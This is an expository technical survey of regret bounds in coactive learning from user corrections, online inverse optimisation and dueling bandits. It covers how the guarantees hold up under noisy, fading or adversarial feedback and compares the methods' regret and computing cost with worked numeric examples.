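In the earlier run with options a = (1, 0), b = (0.7, 0.7) and c = (0, 1), this learner with λ = 1 makes the same four proposals as the perceptron if it also starts with a, so its summed regret is again 0.74. Its final weights, (0.321, 0.393), rank c above a, as the person does, whereas the perceptron's weights tied them. The determinant of A has grown from 1 to 4.48, so H is 1.50. The largest difference in value between options is 0.38, so the bound on the gains is 1.79, and their actual total is 0.56. The perceptron's bound on the same gains is 4 after four rounds and keeps rising, while this learner's bound stays at 1.79 as long as the person accepts b.

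In Sakaue's experiments, the projection-free method was faster than the online Newton step and had lower regret.

### Any improvement will do

Both proofs need only that the learner proposes its own highest-scoring option, that the person's answer is no worse than the proposal, and that the differences in value are limited. The person doesn't have to return the best option. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* makes this point explicitly for a newer algorithm, where the attending physician's choice need only be at least as good as the resident's by the attending physician's own criterion. The bound then limits the total gain in value from the learner's proposals to the person's answers.

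Dividing a bound on the gains by α gives a bound on regret, as in the perceptron's proof. With strictly α-informative feedback, the summed regret of each Newton-style method is therefore at most of order (n log T)/α. In the run above, where α = 0.5, the bound on regret is 3.59. The summed regret of a learner that proposed option a in every round would exceed that bound in round 10.

This probably explains the unexpected result from 2015. The second-order perceptron uses the same kind of update, so its ordinary regret should have been logarithmic as long as the simulated people never returned anything worse than the proposal.

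The argument depends on every correction being an improvement. If a stray click makes a ranking worse, the gain is negative but its square is positive. The square is then greater than B times the gain, so the bound needs an additional term.

### From logarithmic to finite

Total regret of order log T still grows without limit as T increases. Gollapudi and colleagues had also found a bound that does not depend on T, but it was exponential in n log n. In 2026 a series of papers showed that total regret can stay finite without being exponentially large.

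Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, did so for option sets that are M-convex. Roughly, this means that one can turn any option into any other by exchanging one item at a time without leaving the set. Suppose a person may pick any two of the films A, B, C and D. They can get from {A, B} to {C, D} by swapping A for C and then B for D, because the intermediate pair {B, C} is also allowed. If {A, B} and {C, D} were the only choices, the set would not be M-convex, because swapping one film in either pair would give a pair that isn't allowed. Other M-convex sets include the spanning trees of a network and the possible ways to split an order of fixed total quantity among several products.

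M-convexity makes the best option very informative. If the person picks A and C out of the four films, each must be worth at least as much as either B or D, because otherwise a swap would have improved the choice. A choice between two double bills shows only which one has the higher total value.

A simple learner for M-convex sets keeps a list of such comparisons and proposes an option using any weights that agree with it. If no two items have the same weight, each wrong proposal adds at least one comparison to the list. Ten items form 45 pairs, so the learner can make at most 45 wrong proposals. For n items, this gives a regret bound of order n². Oki and Sakaue improve the bound to order n log n by tracking how much of the space of possible weights remains, and prove a lower bound of order n.

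Unlike the Newton argument, this one fails if the person returns an improvement that isn't the best option. Suppose A, B, C and D are worth 4, 0, 3 and 1, and the learner proposes {B, D}. The person returns {A, D}, which raises the value from 1 to 5, although {A, C} would be worth 7. The learner would wrongly conclude that D is worth more than C.

*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gave the first finite bound of order n for arbitrary option sets. The method covers the space of possible weights with grids of candidate weight vectors, using many levels of fineness at once. Each candidate votes for every option that is close to the best under its own weights, and the learner proposes the option whose votes have the largest total weight. If a candidate did not vote for the person's answer, it loses its vote permanently. If it voted for the answer but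 not for the proposal, the weight of its vote doubles. At every level, some candidate close to the hidden weights survives, and its vote doubles whenever the learner makes a large enough mistake. The total weight of the votes never rises, so the number of large mistakes is limited.

Using several grid levels removes the logarithm. A single grid would ignore gaps smaller than its spacing, and these could add up over many rounds. However, a good candidate's survival depends on the person returning the best option. If the person returns only an improvement, that answer might conflict with the most accurate candidate and eliminate it.

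### A finite bound for improvements

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* reached the same order with a method that does carry over to improvements. It changes how much each correction adds to the Newton matrix. With a single feature, the matrix is a number. In the ordinary Newton method, this number grows in proportion to the number of corrections t, and each correction adds about 1/t to the regret bound, for a total of about log T. The new method divides each addition to the matrix by a measure of how unfamiliar the direction still is, which makes the number grow like t². The terms in the regret bound then shrink like 1/t², so their total stays bounded however long the learner runs. With n features the total is still bounded, but the bound increases with n.

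According to the paper, an AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from an initial prompt without further human help. The authors then checked the proof and extended it.

This left a gap between the upper bound of order n and the lower bound of √n, for features and weights of length at most 1. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) closed the gap with a randomised algorithm whose expected regret is at most 2²¹√n. This settles the order of growth in n, but the constant is about two million. With ten features the bound is 6.6 million, which is more than any learner could lose in three million rounds. The analysis also assumes that the person returns the best option.

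Gupta and colleagues then achieved a bound below 13√n with a deterministic algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Their learner can undo old additions to the matrix. Each addition shortens later steps in its direction, which helps while the weights remain near the point where the learner made it. Once the weights have moved far away in that direction, the learner cancels the addition. The earlier method made permanent additions and had to keep them small, which increased its bound by a factor of √n. The new bound also requires only that the person's answer be no worse than the proposal. For strictly α-informative feedback, the summed regret is therefore below 13√n / α over any number of rounds.

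A learner with finite total regret can still make infinitely many mistakes, as long as the regret from each one shrinks fast enough. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) guarantees both finite total regret and finitely many mistakes, but only in a narrower setting where the options have bounded whole-number features and the best option is unique.

### Regret and computing cost

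The table compares how the bounds grow for ten features and a million rounds, leaving out constants. The computation figures exclude the search for the highest-scoring option. Every method proposes the best option under a single estimate of the weights, except the two voting-style methods, the multiscale vote and the matrix weights.

| Method | Order of summed regret | n = 10, T = 1,000,000 | Order of computing cost per round |
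|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | √T | 1,000 | n |
| Centre of enclosing sphere | n⁴ ln T | 138,000 | polynomial in n and T |
| Centre of mass | n ln T | 138 | n⁵T³ or more (estimate) |
| Online Newton step | n ln T | 138 | n², plus about n³ for the projection |
| Second-order perceptron without projection | n ln T | 138 | n² |
| Multiscale vote | n | 10 | T to a power of order n |
| Newton matrix with rescaled additions | n | 10 | n² |
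| Multiscale matrix weights | √n | 3 | nT to a power of order n |
| Newton matrix with cancelled additions | √n | 3 | n² ln T on average |

After a million rounds with ten features, √T is 1,000 and n ln T is 138, but this difference depends heavily on the number of features. n ln T falls below √T after about 8,100 rounds with ten features, but only after about 180 million with the 700 features of the Yahoo search data. The bound of order n⁴ ln T takes about 60 billion rounds to fall below √T, even with ten features.

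The methods differ even more in how much computation they need. For the same ten features and million rounds, n² is 100 operations and n³ is 1,000, but n⁵T³ is 10²³, which is far too many to run. Sakaue and colleagues estimated the n⁵T³ figure from a straightforward implementation, because the original paper claims only that the total is polynomial. The n² ln T in the last row, about 1,400 operations, applies to a variant by Gupta and colleagues that skips updates too small to matter. The original version takes about ten million operations a round on average.

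The constants in the bounds also matter. If the features and weights have length at most 1 and the feedback is perfect, the perceptron's regret bound for a million rounds is 2,000. The second-order perceptron without projection has a bound of about 270 at λ = 1, the method with rescaled additions about 208, and the method with cancelled additions about 40.

The perceptron's guarantee doesn't depend on the number of features, n, so it remains better than the bound of Gupta and colleagues until there are about 41 times as many rounds as features, or some 28,000 rounds for 700 features. Together, the two algorithms' guarantees match the best possible summed regret, up to constants, in the error-free case at α = 1. That regret grows like √T, where T is the number of rounds, while there are fewer rounds than features, and then levels off at about √n.

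## How much error in the feedback can the guarantees absorb?

The logarithmic and finite bounds assume that no answer is worse than the proposal, and a single stray click on a poor page breaks that assumption. The preference perceptron's theorem doesn't need it. It covers every possible sequence of answers, and errors enter only through the slack:

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) Σₜ ξₜ + 2R‖w⋆‖ / (α√T)

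### What the slack term means

Shivaswamy and Joachims note that feedback of any quality fits the model with enough slack, so the theorem is informative only when the slack is small. In the earlier run with options a, b and c, no proposal can lose more than 0.38, so the bound would be uninformative if the mean slack divided by α reached 0.38. Changing tastes also create slack, because the theorem compares every answer with one fixed w⋆.

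No algorithm could remove the slack term from the regret bound. If a person always returns the proposal unchanged, every gain is zero and every slack is α times the gap, so the mean slack divided by α equals the average regret. The bound then exceeds the average regret only by its second term, which tends to zero.

Suppose two options have a single feature, +1 for the first and −1 for the second, and two people have hidden weights of 1 and −1. Each person loses 2 whenever they get the wrong option, but both return every proposal unchanged, so the learner can't tell them apart. If it proposes the first option in a share p of the rounds, the average regret is 2(1 − p) for the person with weight 1 and 2p for the other. At least one of them therefore loses an average of 1 or more per round, forever. That person's slack term equals their loss, so no algorithm can guarantee a bound with a smaller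 multiple of the slack term.

### Errors that shrink and errors that persist

What matters most is how much harm the errors do once the proposals are already good. Suppose that in a random 10% of rounds the answer loses as much as the whole gap, and that in the other 90% it gains half the gap. A mistake can then be very costly when the proposal is terrible, but it does little damage when the proposal is nearly perfect. The expected gain is

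0.9 × 0.5 × gap − 0.1 × gap = 0.35 × gap

The feedback is 0.35-informative in expectation with no slack, so expected regret tends to zero. Without the mistakes, α would have been 0.5 instead of 0.35. The mistakes raise the bound by a factor of 0.5/0.35, or about 1.4, so the learner needs about twice as many rounds for the same guarantee.

If each mistake instead costs a constant 0.2, however good the proposal was, the expected gain is

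0.9 × 0.5 × gap − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.45 × gap − 0.02

At α = 0.45 the slack is 0.02 in every round, which adds a constant term of 0.02/0.45, or about 0.044, to the bound. If R and ‖w⋆‖ are 1, the other term has also fallen to about 0.044 after 10,000 rounds, so more rounds can at most halve the bound. The good and bad answers cancel out when the gap is 0.044, and the average answer is worse than the proposal when the gap is smaller.

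The perceptron can get stuck at such a floor. In the run with three options it settled on b, the best option, with weights (0.4, 0.4). Suppose the person now makes a mistake in 10% of rounds, returning a when the proposal is b, or accepting a when the proposal is a. When the person returns a in place of b, the weights change to (0.7, −0.3). Option a then scores 0.7 and b only 0.28, so the learner proposes a until the person corrects it, which restores the weights to (0.4, 0.4). The learner alternates between these two states forever, proposing a in 10% of rounds and losing 0.38 each time, for an average regret of 0.038. The expected gain in this example is always the gap minus 0.038, so the regret is exactly the floor that the theorem gives at α = 1.

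The perceptron doesn't change its weights when a proposal is accepted, so nine acceptances of b have no effect, while one mistake changes the next proposal. A learner that counted acceptances would soon keep proposing b and avoid this loss. This floor is therefore a weakness of the perceptron, whereas no algorithm can help a person who never corrects anything.

Research on learning from stored click logs has found a similar limit. More data averages out random errors, but it can't remove a consistent bias. Clicks have such a bias because people mostly look at the top of the page. In the experiments of *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), an ordinary ranking SVM did not improve with five times as much training data, while a version that reweighted the clicks to correct for the bias kept improving. The corrected version's advantage also grew with the amount of random error,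 up to a level at which 59.8% of all clicks were on irrelevant documents.

### Simulated people with noisy ratings

For the comparison with the ranking SVM, Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated noisy answers from searchers who followed the human ratings among the top 10 pages, and from film viewers who returned a film rated just above the recommended one. The researchers also simulated searchers who looked at the top 25 pages and viewers who returned the highest-rated film remaining.

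On the search data, regret again levelled off above zero. On the film data, it was higher than with noise-free answers. Shivaswamy and Joachims consider both results consistent with the theorem, although the theorem only gives an upper limit on regret and doesn't determine where it will settle. Even with noisy answers, updating in batches slowed learning by much less than the bound allows.

The person who looked at 25 pages caused slightly higher regret than the one who looked at 10. Shivaswamy and Joachims attribute this to errors in the ratings. Someone who picks the highest-rated pages from a longer list is more likely to pick pages whose ratings are too high. Suppose one page is worth 3 and the others are each worth 2, but each of the others has a 10% chance of being rated 4 by mistake. The chance that at least one of them is rated above the best page is 61% in a list of 10 pages and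 92% in a list of 25. Looking further down the list also turns up more good pages, which may be why the difference in the experiment was small.

In the search experiment, the simulated person follows the human ratings exactly, but regret is computed from the linear utility that best fits those ratings. An answer can therefore be right by the ratings and still have slack, which counts as error. Part of the regret floor may come from features that are too limited to express what the raters wanted. The learner can't distinguish this from carelessness, and the theorem treats the two alike.

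### Stabilising the perceptron with random swaps

Raman, Joachims and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* that existing coactive algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when bias and noise are significant. They proposed showing people slightly perturbed options, such as rankings with small random changes.

Search engines had used a similar trick before to collect cleaner data. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* describes FairPairs, which randomly flips neighbouring results before the user sees them. This also allows a measure of confidence that a particular pair is in the right order.

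A made-up example with two neighbouring pages shows why flipping helps. Page A is better than page B. A click on the lower page alone counts as a correction, and anything else counts as acceptance. People are reluctant to look down the list, so only 30% click on A alone when it is the lower page. When B is the lower page, 10% click on B alone by mistake.

Without flips, the perceptron has the same problem as in the run with three options. While A is on top, only mistaken clicks change the weights, and eventually they put B on top. B then stays there until somebody clicks on A. In the long run, B is on top in 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or a quarter, of the rounds.

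Now suppose the learner decides the order by tossing a coin, regardless of its weights. In half the rounds, A is the lower page and gets a correcting click 30% of the time. In the other half, B is the lower page and gets a mistaken click 10% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, A gets about 150 updates in its favour and B gets about 50. A's lead in the weights keeps growing, and a stray click can no longer overturn it.

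Flipping by coin toss puts B on top in half of the rounds, which is worse than the quarter without flips. The learner has now learned the right order but doesn't always show it. The flips are still worthwhile if neighbouring pages are close in value and if what the learner finds out also improves its rankings for other queries. A service could also flip less often once the order is clear. The perceptron's proof also limits how far a perturbation can go, because it relies on the learner showing the option with the highest score, which keeps the weights from growing too fast. A perturbation must therefore not lower the score of the displayed option by much.

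Raman and colleagues proved bounds on the average regret of their perturbed algorithm. The algorithm substantially outperformed existing methods on benchmark data and in a study with users of a live search engine. The live study is the more persuasive test because its noise and bias came from real people rather than from assumptions about how to simulate them.

### When good rounds can't make up for bad ones

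In the perceptron's bound, the negative slack of good rounds offsets the positive slack of bad ones. Shivaswamy and Joachims lose this advantage when they measure the learner by a convex function of the gap, such as its square. Their bounds for convex losses use the clipped slack,

ξₜ⁺ = max(0, ξₜ)

which counts a better-than-required round as zero. If the slope of the loss never exceeds G, the errors add up to 2G/α times the mean clipped slack to the bound on the average loss.

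This is because a convex loss gives rounds different weights. The loss in a round exceeds its minimum by at most the slope times the gap, and the gap equals (gain + slack)/α. With ordinary regret the slope is 1 in every round, so the slacks add up. With a convex loss, the slope might be 0.1 in a round with a slack of −0.2 and 1 in a round with a slack of 0.2. The slacks sum to zero, but weighted by the slopes they sum to 0.18. The learner doesn't know the slopes, so the proof takes the worst case and doesn't let the negative slack offset the positive one.

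Random errors within a round still cancel, because the version for expected feedback clips the expected slack. In the opening search example, a person who clicks on B and D three times out of four and on C otherwise has an expected slack of zero at α = 0.39, which clipping doesn't change. If the same answers came in a fixed order instead, with every fourth one wrong, and the proposal stayed the same, the clipped slack would average about 0.28.

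A bound of order 1/√T does not require clipping. A loss with slope at most G exceeds its minimum by at most G times the gap, so the average convex loss of the ordinary preference perceptron exceeds the minimum by at most G times its average regret. The bound on that regret contains the unclipped slack. Clipping matters for the faster rate of log(T)/T, which the second-order perceptron achieves for strongly convex losses. Its bound contains both the clipped slack and its square, so a few large errors can make the bound much larger. Shivaswamy and Joachims suggest that the second-order perceptron may be quite useful when the data have little noise.

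### Newton-style methods with imperfect answers

The proof for the online Newton step with error-free feedback uses the inequality rₜ² ≤ B rₜ, where rₜ is the gain plus a nonnegative term and B is the limit on the size of rₜ. A harmful answer can make rₜ negative, and the inequality then fails.

Sakaue and colleagues repaired the proof by adding a term for the errors. Call the amount by which an answer is worse than the proposal its harm, with zero harm if it is no worse. If rₜ is negative, then −rₜ is at most the harm, and rₜ² is at most −B rₜ. In every case,

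rₜ² ≤ B rₜ + 2B × harmₜ

Sakaue and colleagues state the result in terms of the total shortfall Δ, which is the utility of the best options minus that of the person's answers, summed over all rounds. (This Δ is unrelated to the feature differences Δₜ.) The harm in a round never exceeds that round's shortfall, because no proposal is better than the best option.

With the step size from the error-free proof, the bound on the total gain rises by Δ/2. A smaller step size η gives less weight to the squares, but it also increases the main term, which is of order (n log T)/η. The best compromise depends on Δ, which the learner doesn't know. Sakaue and colleagues therefore use MetaGrad, an existing method that runs about log T copies of the Newton step with different step sizes. It proposes options using a weighted average of the copies' weight vectors and gives more influence to the copies that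 have done well so far. The total gain is then at most of order

n log T + √(Δ n log T)

The bound holds even if Δ is not known in advance, and it reduces to the earlier n log T when there are no errors. Each round takes about log T times as much computation as a single Newton step.

Sakaue's projection-free method needs no parallel copies for a similar guarantee. In its proof, negative gains raise the limit on the sum of squared gains from BS to BS plus 2B times the total harm. With H still growing at most like n log T, the bound on the total gain S becomes

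S ≤ BH + √(H × (λ‖w⋆‖² + 2B × total harm))

With improvement feedback, harm and shortfall differ greatly. A person who always improves the proposal but never finds the best option causes no harm, although the shortfall grows in every round. Both proofs depend only on the total harm, so this person's answers don't weaken the bound on the gain.

### Regret against the answers or against the best options

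The total gain is the learner's regret against the person's actual answers. Sakaue and colleagues chose this measure because regret against the best options could grow in proportion to T. This could happen if the person always picked an option whose features are all zero, since the answers would then contain no information about the weights.

The two measures differ by exactly the total shortfall, because in every round the gap equals the gain plus the shortfall. Summed regret against the best options is therefore at most of order

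Δ + n log T + √(Δ n log T)

and the linear term has returned. Suppose that there are ten features and a million rounds, and that the answers fall short of the best options by 0.01 on average, so that Δ is 10,000. Leaving out constants, the regret against the answers is at most 138 + 1,175 = 1,313, or about 0.0013 per round. Against the best options it is at most 11,313, or about 0.011 per round. Nearly all of the second figure is the person's own shortfall.

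For regret against the best options, MetaGrad's square root makes little difference. The plain Newton step has a bound of 1.5Δ plus a term of order n log T, so MetaGrad saves at most a third of the part that is proportional to Δ. The square root matters more when the aim is to predict what the person will choose. If contexts and answers are independent draws from a fixed source and no answer falls short by more than δ, one can average the learner's weights over all T rounds. Sakaue and colleagues measure how badly a set of weights explains a new answer by how far that answer falls short of the best option under those weights. In expectation, the averaged weights do worse than the true weights by at most the order of

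(n log T)/T + √(δ n log T / T)

With δ = 0.1 and ten features, this is about 0.04 after 10,000 rounds and 0.004 after a million. If the bound had a linear term in Δ, it would include a constant that more data could not remove.

The basic perceptron's limit on the total gain, 2R‖w⋆‖√T, doesn't depend on the quality of the answers. In the example with ten features and a million rounds, it is 2,000 if the vectors have length at most 1. MetaGrad's bound is lower if the average shortfall is below roughly 0.025 per round, again ignoring constants. If the errors are larger, MetaGrad still has a bound of order √T log log T.

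### A limited number of wrong answers

Oki and Sakaue instead count the rounds in which the answer is wrong, rather than adding up how wrong the answers are. They do this for M-convex option sets, the kind connected by single-item swaps, by extending their learner that keeps a list of comparisons between items. If up to C answers are not the best option, the extended method's regret is at most order (C + 1) n log n, and the method doesn't require C as an input.

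The method checks the list for contradictions. Suppose that A is worth more than B and B more than C, and that the person picks one item at a time. They first pick A over B and then, by mistake, C over B. These answers don't contradict each other, and if the next choice is between A and B, the learner still correctly proposes A. Later the person picks B over C. This contradicts their earlier choice of C over B, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong. The learner can't tell which, so it deletes the whole list and starts again.

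Every restart requires at least one new wrong answer, so there are at most C restarts, and the regret between restarts is at most of order n log n. The argument still holds if some wrong comparisons never lead to a contradiction. If an answer adds nothing to the list, the learner had proposed that same answer. A choice between two single items is a choice from an M-convex set, so the bound also covers wrong picks between two items.

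Each mistake can add a lot of regret, because the learner may have to relearn everything. The table compares the orders of the bounds on regret, measured against the person's answers, for ten features and a million rounds. It leaves out constants and assumes that each wrong answer has a shortfall of 1 and that every other answer is the best option.

| Method | Order of summed regret | No wrong answers | 5 wrong answers | 1,000 wrong answers |
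|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | √T | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MetaGrad | n ln T + √(Δ n ln T) | 138 | 164 | 510 |
| Restarts, M-convex sets only | (C + 1) n ln n | 23 | 138 | 23,000 |

With seven or more wrong answers, MetaGrad's bound is lower than the restarting method's. The restarting method suits long runs with very few mistakes because its bound doesn't grow with T. It still counts an improvement as wrong if it isn't the best option, and it can't allow ties between items, since a tie could produce a contradiction without any mistake.

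The regret against the best options is each figure plus the total shortfall, which is 5 or 1,000 here. Oki and Sakaue point out that this adds at most order C, which their bound already contains. They also state that regret against the actual answers is of order C in the worst case, so the choice of measure hardly matters, but that can't be true for every learner when there are many errors. If all million answers were wrong, C would be a million. With vectors of length at most 1, the perceptron's regret against those answers would be at most 2,000, while its regret against the best options could be hundreds of times larger.

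## What is lost when the person only picks between two options?

In a dueling bandit, the person only picks one of two options that the learner supplies. This is easier than returning an improved option, but it can give the learner far less information.

### From utility to choice

Most models of such picks assume that the person has a utility but sometimes chooses the worse option, more often when the two are close. A link function σ turns the difference in utility into a probability:

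P(the person picks y over y′) = σ(U(y) − U(y′))

Yue and Joachims (2009) used this model for search engines in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. Their link functions rise from 0 to 1 and equal ½ when the utilities are the same. A common choice is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

In the earlier run with three options, a was worth 0.6, c 0.8 and b 0.98. With a logistic link, the person picks b over a 59% of the time and over c 54% of the time. If all the utilities were ten times larger, these figures would be 98% and 86%.

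This inconsistency is useful to the learner. If the learner knows the link function, it can infer a utility difference of 0.38 from the 59% pick rate, whereas it can never learn the size of a difference from error-free corrections. But it takes about 110 picks between b and a for the pick rate to differ from 50% by two standard errors, and about 500 between b and c. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the assumed link function, and the learner can't infer the size of the difference if the person always picks the better option.

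Yue and Joachims define regret in terms of choice probabilities. For each of the two options shown, they take the probability that the person would prefer the best option, b, and subtract ½. The regret of the duel is the sum of the two results, so a duel between a and c has a regret of 0.094 + 0.045 = 0.139. Both options count because the person has to look at both, so the learner's experiments add to its regret. The regret is zero only when the learner shows b as both options. In coactive learning, the person's search for a better option adds nothing to the regret.

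### Trying random directions

Yue and Joachims proposed an algorithm called dueling bandit gradient descent. It keeps a current point w, such as the weights of a ranking function with d features, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Form a trial point w + δu.
3. Show the person the results of both points and observe which one wins.
4. If the trial point wins, move w to w + γu. Otherwise leave w where it is.

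If a step would leave the permitted region, the learner moves the point back into it. A search engine can do step 3 by interleaving, which mixes the two rankings into one list so that clicks indicate which ranking the person prefers.

The steps go uphill on average because trial points in good directions win more often. If g is the gradient of the utility at w, the trial point wins with a probability of roughly

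½ + σ′(0) × δ × (g · u)

The ½ has no effect on average, since u and −u are equally likely. Averaging (g · u)u over all directions gives g/d, so the average step is γ × σ′(0) × δ × g/d. This step points in the right direction, but its size is divided by d, the number of features.

The Yahoo search data has 700 features. If the trial point is one unit away in a random direction, its component along the best direction is typically only about 1/√700, or 0.04. If utility rises by 1 per unit of distance in the best direction, a person who always picks the better point gains only 0.015 on average over the current point. With logistic choices, the average gain is 0.00036. A person who moved the current option one unit in the best direction would gain 1. In coactive learning terms, picking between the current option and a random neighbour is improvement feedback with a very small α.

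An experiment by Yue and Joachims suggests that trying random directions hurts performance more than seeing only which option wins. They compared their dueling algorithm with bandit gradient descent, which also tries random directions but observes the exact probability that the trial point wins. On artificial utilities with 50 dimensions, the two methods performed very similarly. The dueling algorithm did better than one version of bandit gradient descent on three of the five utilities, despite having less information.

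The guarantee is correspondingly weak. With a permitted region of radius R, and choice probabilities that change by at most L per unit of distance, the expected summed regret is at most about

2T^(3/4) × √(26RdL)

Average regret then shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times for the preference perceptron. In the example with 700 features, R is 1 and L is ¼. Regret as defined here cannot exceed 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative until about round 330 million.

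Learning from picks can be faster than this when the utility is smooth and curves downwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. For such utilities, *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) gives a method with summed regret of order √(T log T), which is optimal apart from the logarithmic factor.

### A direct comparison

In 2015, Shivaswamy and Joachims compared the dueling learner with the preference perceptron on the same search and film data as their other experiments. For web search, they interleaved the rankings from the current and trial weights, then inferred which ranking had won from the simulated person's response to the combined list. The dueling learner's two step sizes need tuning, so they tried 25 combinations and reported results for the one that turned out best.

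Even with this advantage, the dueling learner needed about 28,000 rounds to reach a level of regret that the perceptron reached in under 100. This held for both strictly α-informative answers and noisy ones based on the human ratings. The perceptron also did substantially better on the film data. Interleaving makes little sense for films, so the dueling learner showed two, the person named the better one, and the researchers counted the average utility of the two.

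The search test shows how much information a learner can waste. Both learners had access to the same kind of response, a reordered list, but the dueling learner reduced it to a single bit. A learner could use the whole response without any extra effort from a real searcher.

The film test is less fair to picking. One simulated person compared two films, while the other found a better film in a catalogue of thousands, and counting rounds ignores this difference in effort. If the ratio from the search test carried over to a task with slower corrections, a correction would have to take about 280 times as long as a pick before picking saved time. But that ratio is specific to an algorithm that tries random directions. Later dueling methods for linear utilities estimate the hidden weights from past picks, and the 2015 test doesn't show how the perceptron would compare with them. The test also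 doesn't cover tasks where people can't produce an improvement. Many listeners, for example, can say which of two recordings they prefer but couldn't play either one better.

### Errors that fade

A link function describes a person who is inconsistent but not biased. Other work adds errors that may be chosen to mislead the learner. According to *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied duels among K fixed options in which an adversary corrupts C of the answers. Their algorithm's regret is the best achievable without corruption, plus a term proportional to C. The 2024 paper studies duels that depend on a context, where an adversary controls a minority of the answers.

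An adversary is a pessimistic model of an ordinary person, who may misjudge unfamiliar options at first and then improve. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, assume that the true utility stays fixed while the person's errors shrink. In round t, an error cₜ shifts the perceived difference in utility:

P(the person picks y over y′) = σ(U(y) − U(y′) + cₜ)

The error cₜ in round t has size at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the limit is 1 in the first round, 0.32 in round 100 and 0.1 in round 10,000. Over T rounds, the errors can add up to order T^ρ.

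One might expect this to be much easier than facing an adversary who can make large errors at any time. However, Cheng and colleagues prove that in the worst case every learner's regret is at least of order

d × max(√T, T^ρ)

even if the learner knows ρ. A one-feature version of their construction shows why. Suppose that options are numbers between −0.224 and 0.224 and that the utility of option a is θa − a²/2. One person has θ = 0.224 and another has θ = −0.224, so each person's best option is a = θ. When they compare a with a′, their answers depend on θ only through θ(a − a′), which is never larger than 0.1. Errors of −θ(a − a′) are therefore within the limit in all 10,000 rounds, and they make the two people's answers indistinguishable.

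The learner can do no better than propose a = 0, which loses 0.025 per round for either person. Over 10,000 rounds, it loses 250 for each of the two options it shows, which is T^ρ/4. The misleading errors never exceed the limit for the final round, so this loss doesn't depend on the larger errors allowed early on. A limit that shrinks over time still allows a small, persistent error, whose total effect is already of order T^ρ.

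Cheng and colleagues modified Kumagai's algorithm to match this bound up to logarithmic factors. Their version still compares the current option with a random neighbour, but it takes smaller steps when ρ is large. For 10,000 rounds, the step size at ρ = 0.75 is a tenth of that at ρ = 0.5. The algorithm requires the value of ρ in advance. In simulations with five features and 100,000 rounds, its regret grew more slowly than T^ρ for values of ρ from 0.5 up to but not including 1.

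The proof of the upper bound starts with a rough bound on regret and tightens it in repeated passes. Because the utility is strongly curved, low regret means that the proposals are close to the best option, where errors in the estimated gradient do less damage. A bound on regret therefore gives a smaller bound on the damage from these errors, which in turn gives a better bound on regret. Each pass halves the distance between the exponent of T in the bound and ρ.

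The lower bound has the same order as earlier lower bounds for arbitrary corruption with the same total. Cheng and colleagues say only that this "hints" that fading errors are no easier to handle, because the settings differ. The earlier work concerns K fixed options or linear utilities, and its adversaries reverse a person's choice instead of shifting the perceived utility. For curved utilities, the known guarantees are better when errors fade. If the errors total √T, the algorithm's regret is of order √T when they fade at a known rate, but the bound for arbitrary errors is of order T^(3/4). It is not known whether a better algorithm could close that gap.

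When the person's errors fade over time, the preference perceptron's regret bound grows with T at the same rate as the dueling learner's. If a person who returns improvements misjudges the gain in round t by at most t^(ρ−1), the total slack is at most T^ρ/ρ, and the perceptron's summed regret is of order (T^ρ + √T)/α. The perceptron doesn't need to know ρ. Its bound also has no factor of d, which appears in the dueling learner's bound because that learner has to search for a direction.

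### Several imperfect judges

One way to make up for uninformative answers is to ask several people. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that attempts a task K times. After each attempt, M judges report whether it went better than an attempt by a fixed reference system. The judges may be annotators, experts or automated evaluators.

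An ideal judge would prefer the learner's attempt with a certain probability. Each real judge may deviate from that probability, but the deviations of any one judge add up to at most ω over all K attempts. Shi and colleagues call ω the imperfection budget. Regret is the total shortfall in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the learner's attempt. If the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment, its regret is at most of order

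√(K/M) + ω

leaving out logarithms and the number of features. More judges average out random noise, which reduces the first term, but they needn't cancel one another's biases. With 10,000 attempts and ω = 100, going from one judge to 100 lowers the bound from 200 to 110.

If the learner must also learn how its actions affect the environment, the bound gains another term of order √K. Adding judges doesn't reduce this term, because they all assess the same attempt. The paper's abstract gives the simpler bound but omits the condition that the learner already knows these effects.

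No algorithm can avoid regret of order ω. To prove this, Shi and colleagues consider two possible worlds with two actions each. In the first, an ideal judge prefers action 1 to the reference 51% of the time and action 2 50% of the time. In the second, the percentages are reversed. The real judges toss a coin in both worlds, so the learner can't tell from their answers which world it is in. They deviate from the ideal by 0.01, and only when the learner takes the better action, so the deviations add up to at most 100 over 10,000 attempts. Averaged over the two worlds, the learner takes the worse action half the time and loses 50, however many judges there are.

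A learner that treats the judges as unbiased can do much worse than one that allows for bias. Shi and colleagues show that a standard method, which weights all answers equally and allows only for random noise, can have regret of order ω√K. For ω = 10 and K = 10,000 attempts, this is 1,000, while the bound for their own algorithm is 110 even with a single judge. The standard method underestimates the error in a biased estimate and keeps acting on it. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that were very uncertain given the earlier data, because biased answers have the most influence there. It needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee no longer applies if the true value is higher.

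### A winner or a full ranking

The learner could also show more than two options at a time. The person might then name only the best one or rank them all. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) calculates how many answers of each kind a learner needs to recover the order of k items.

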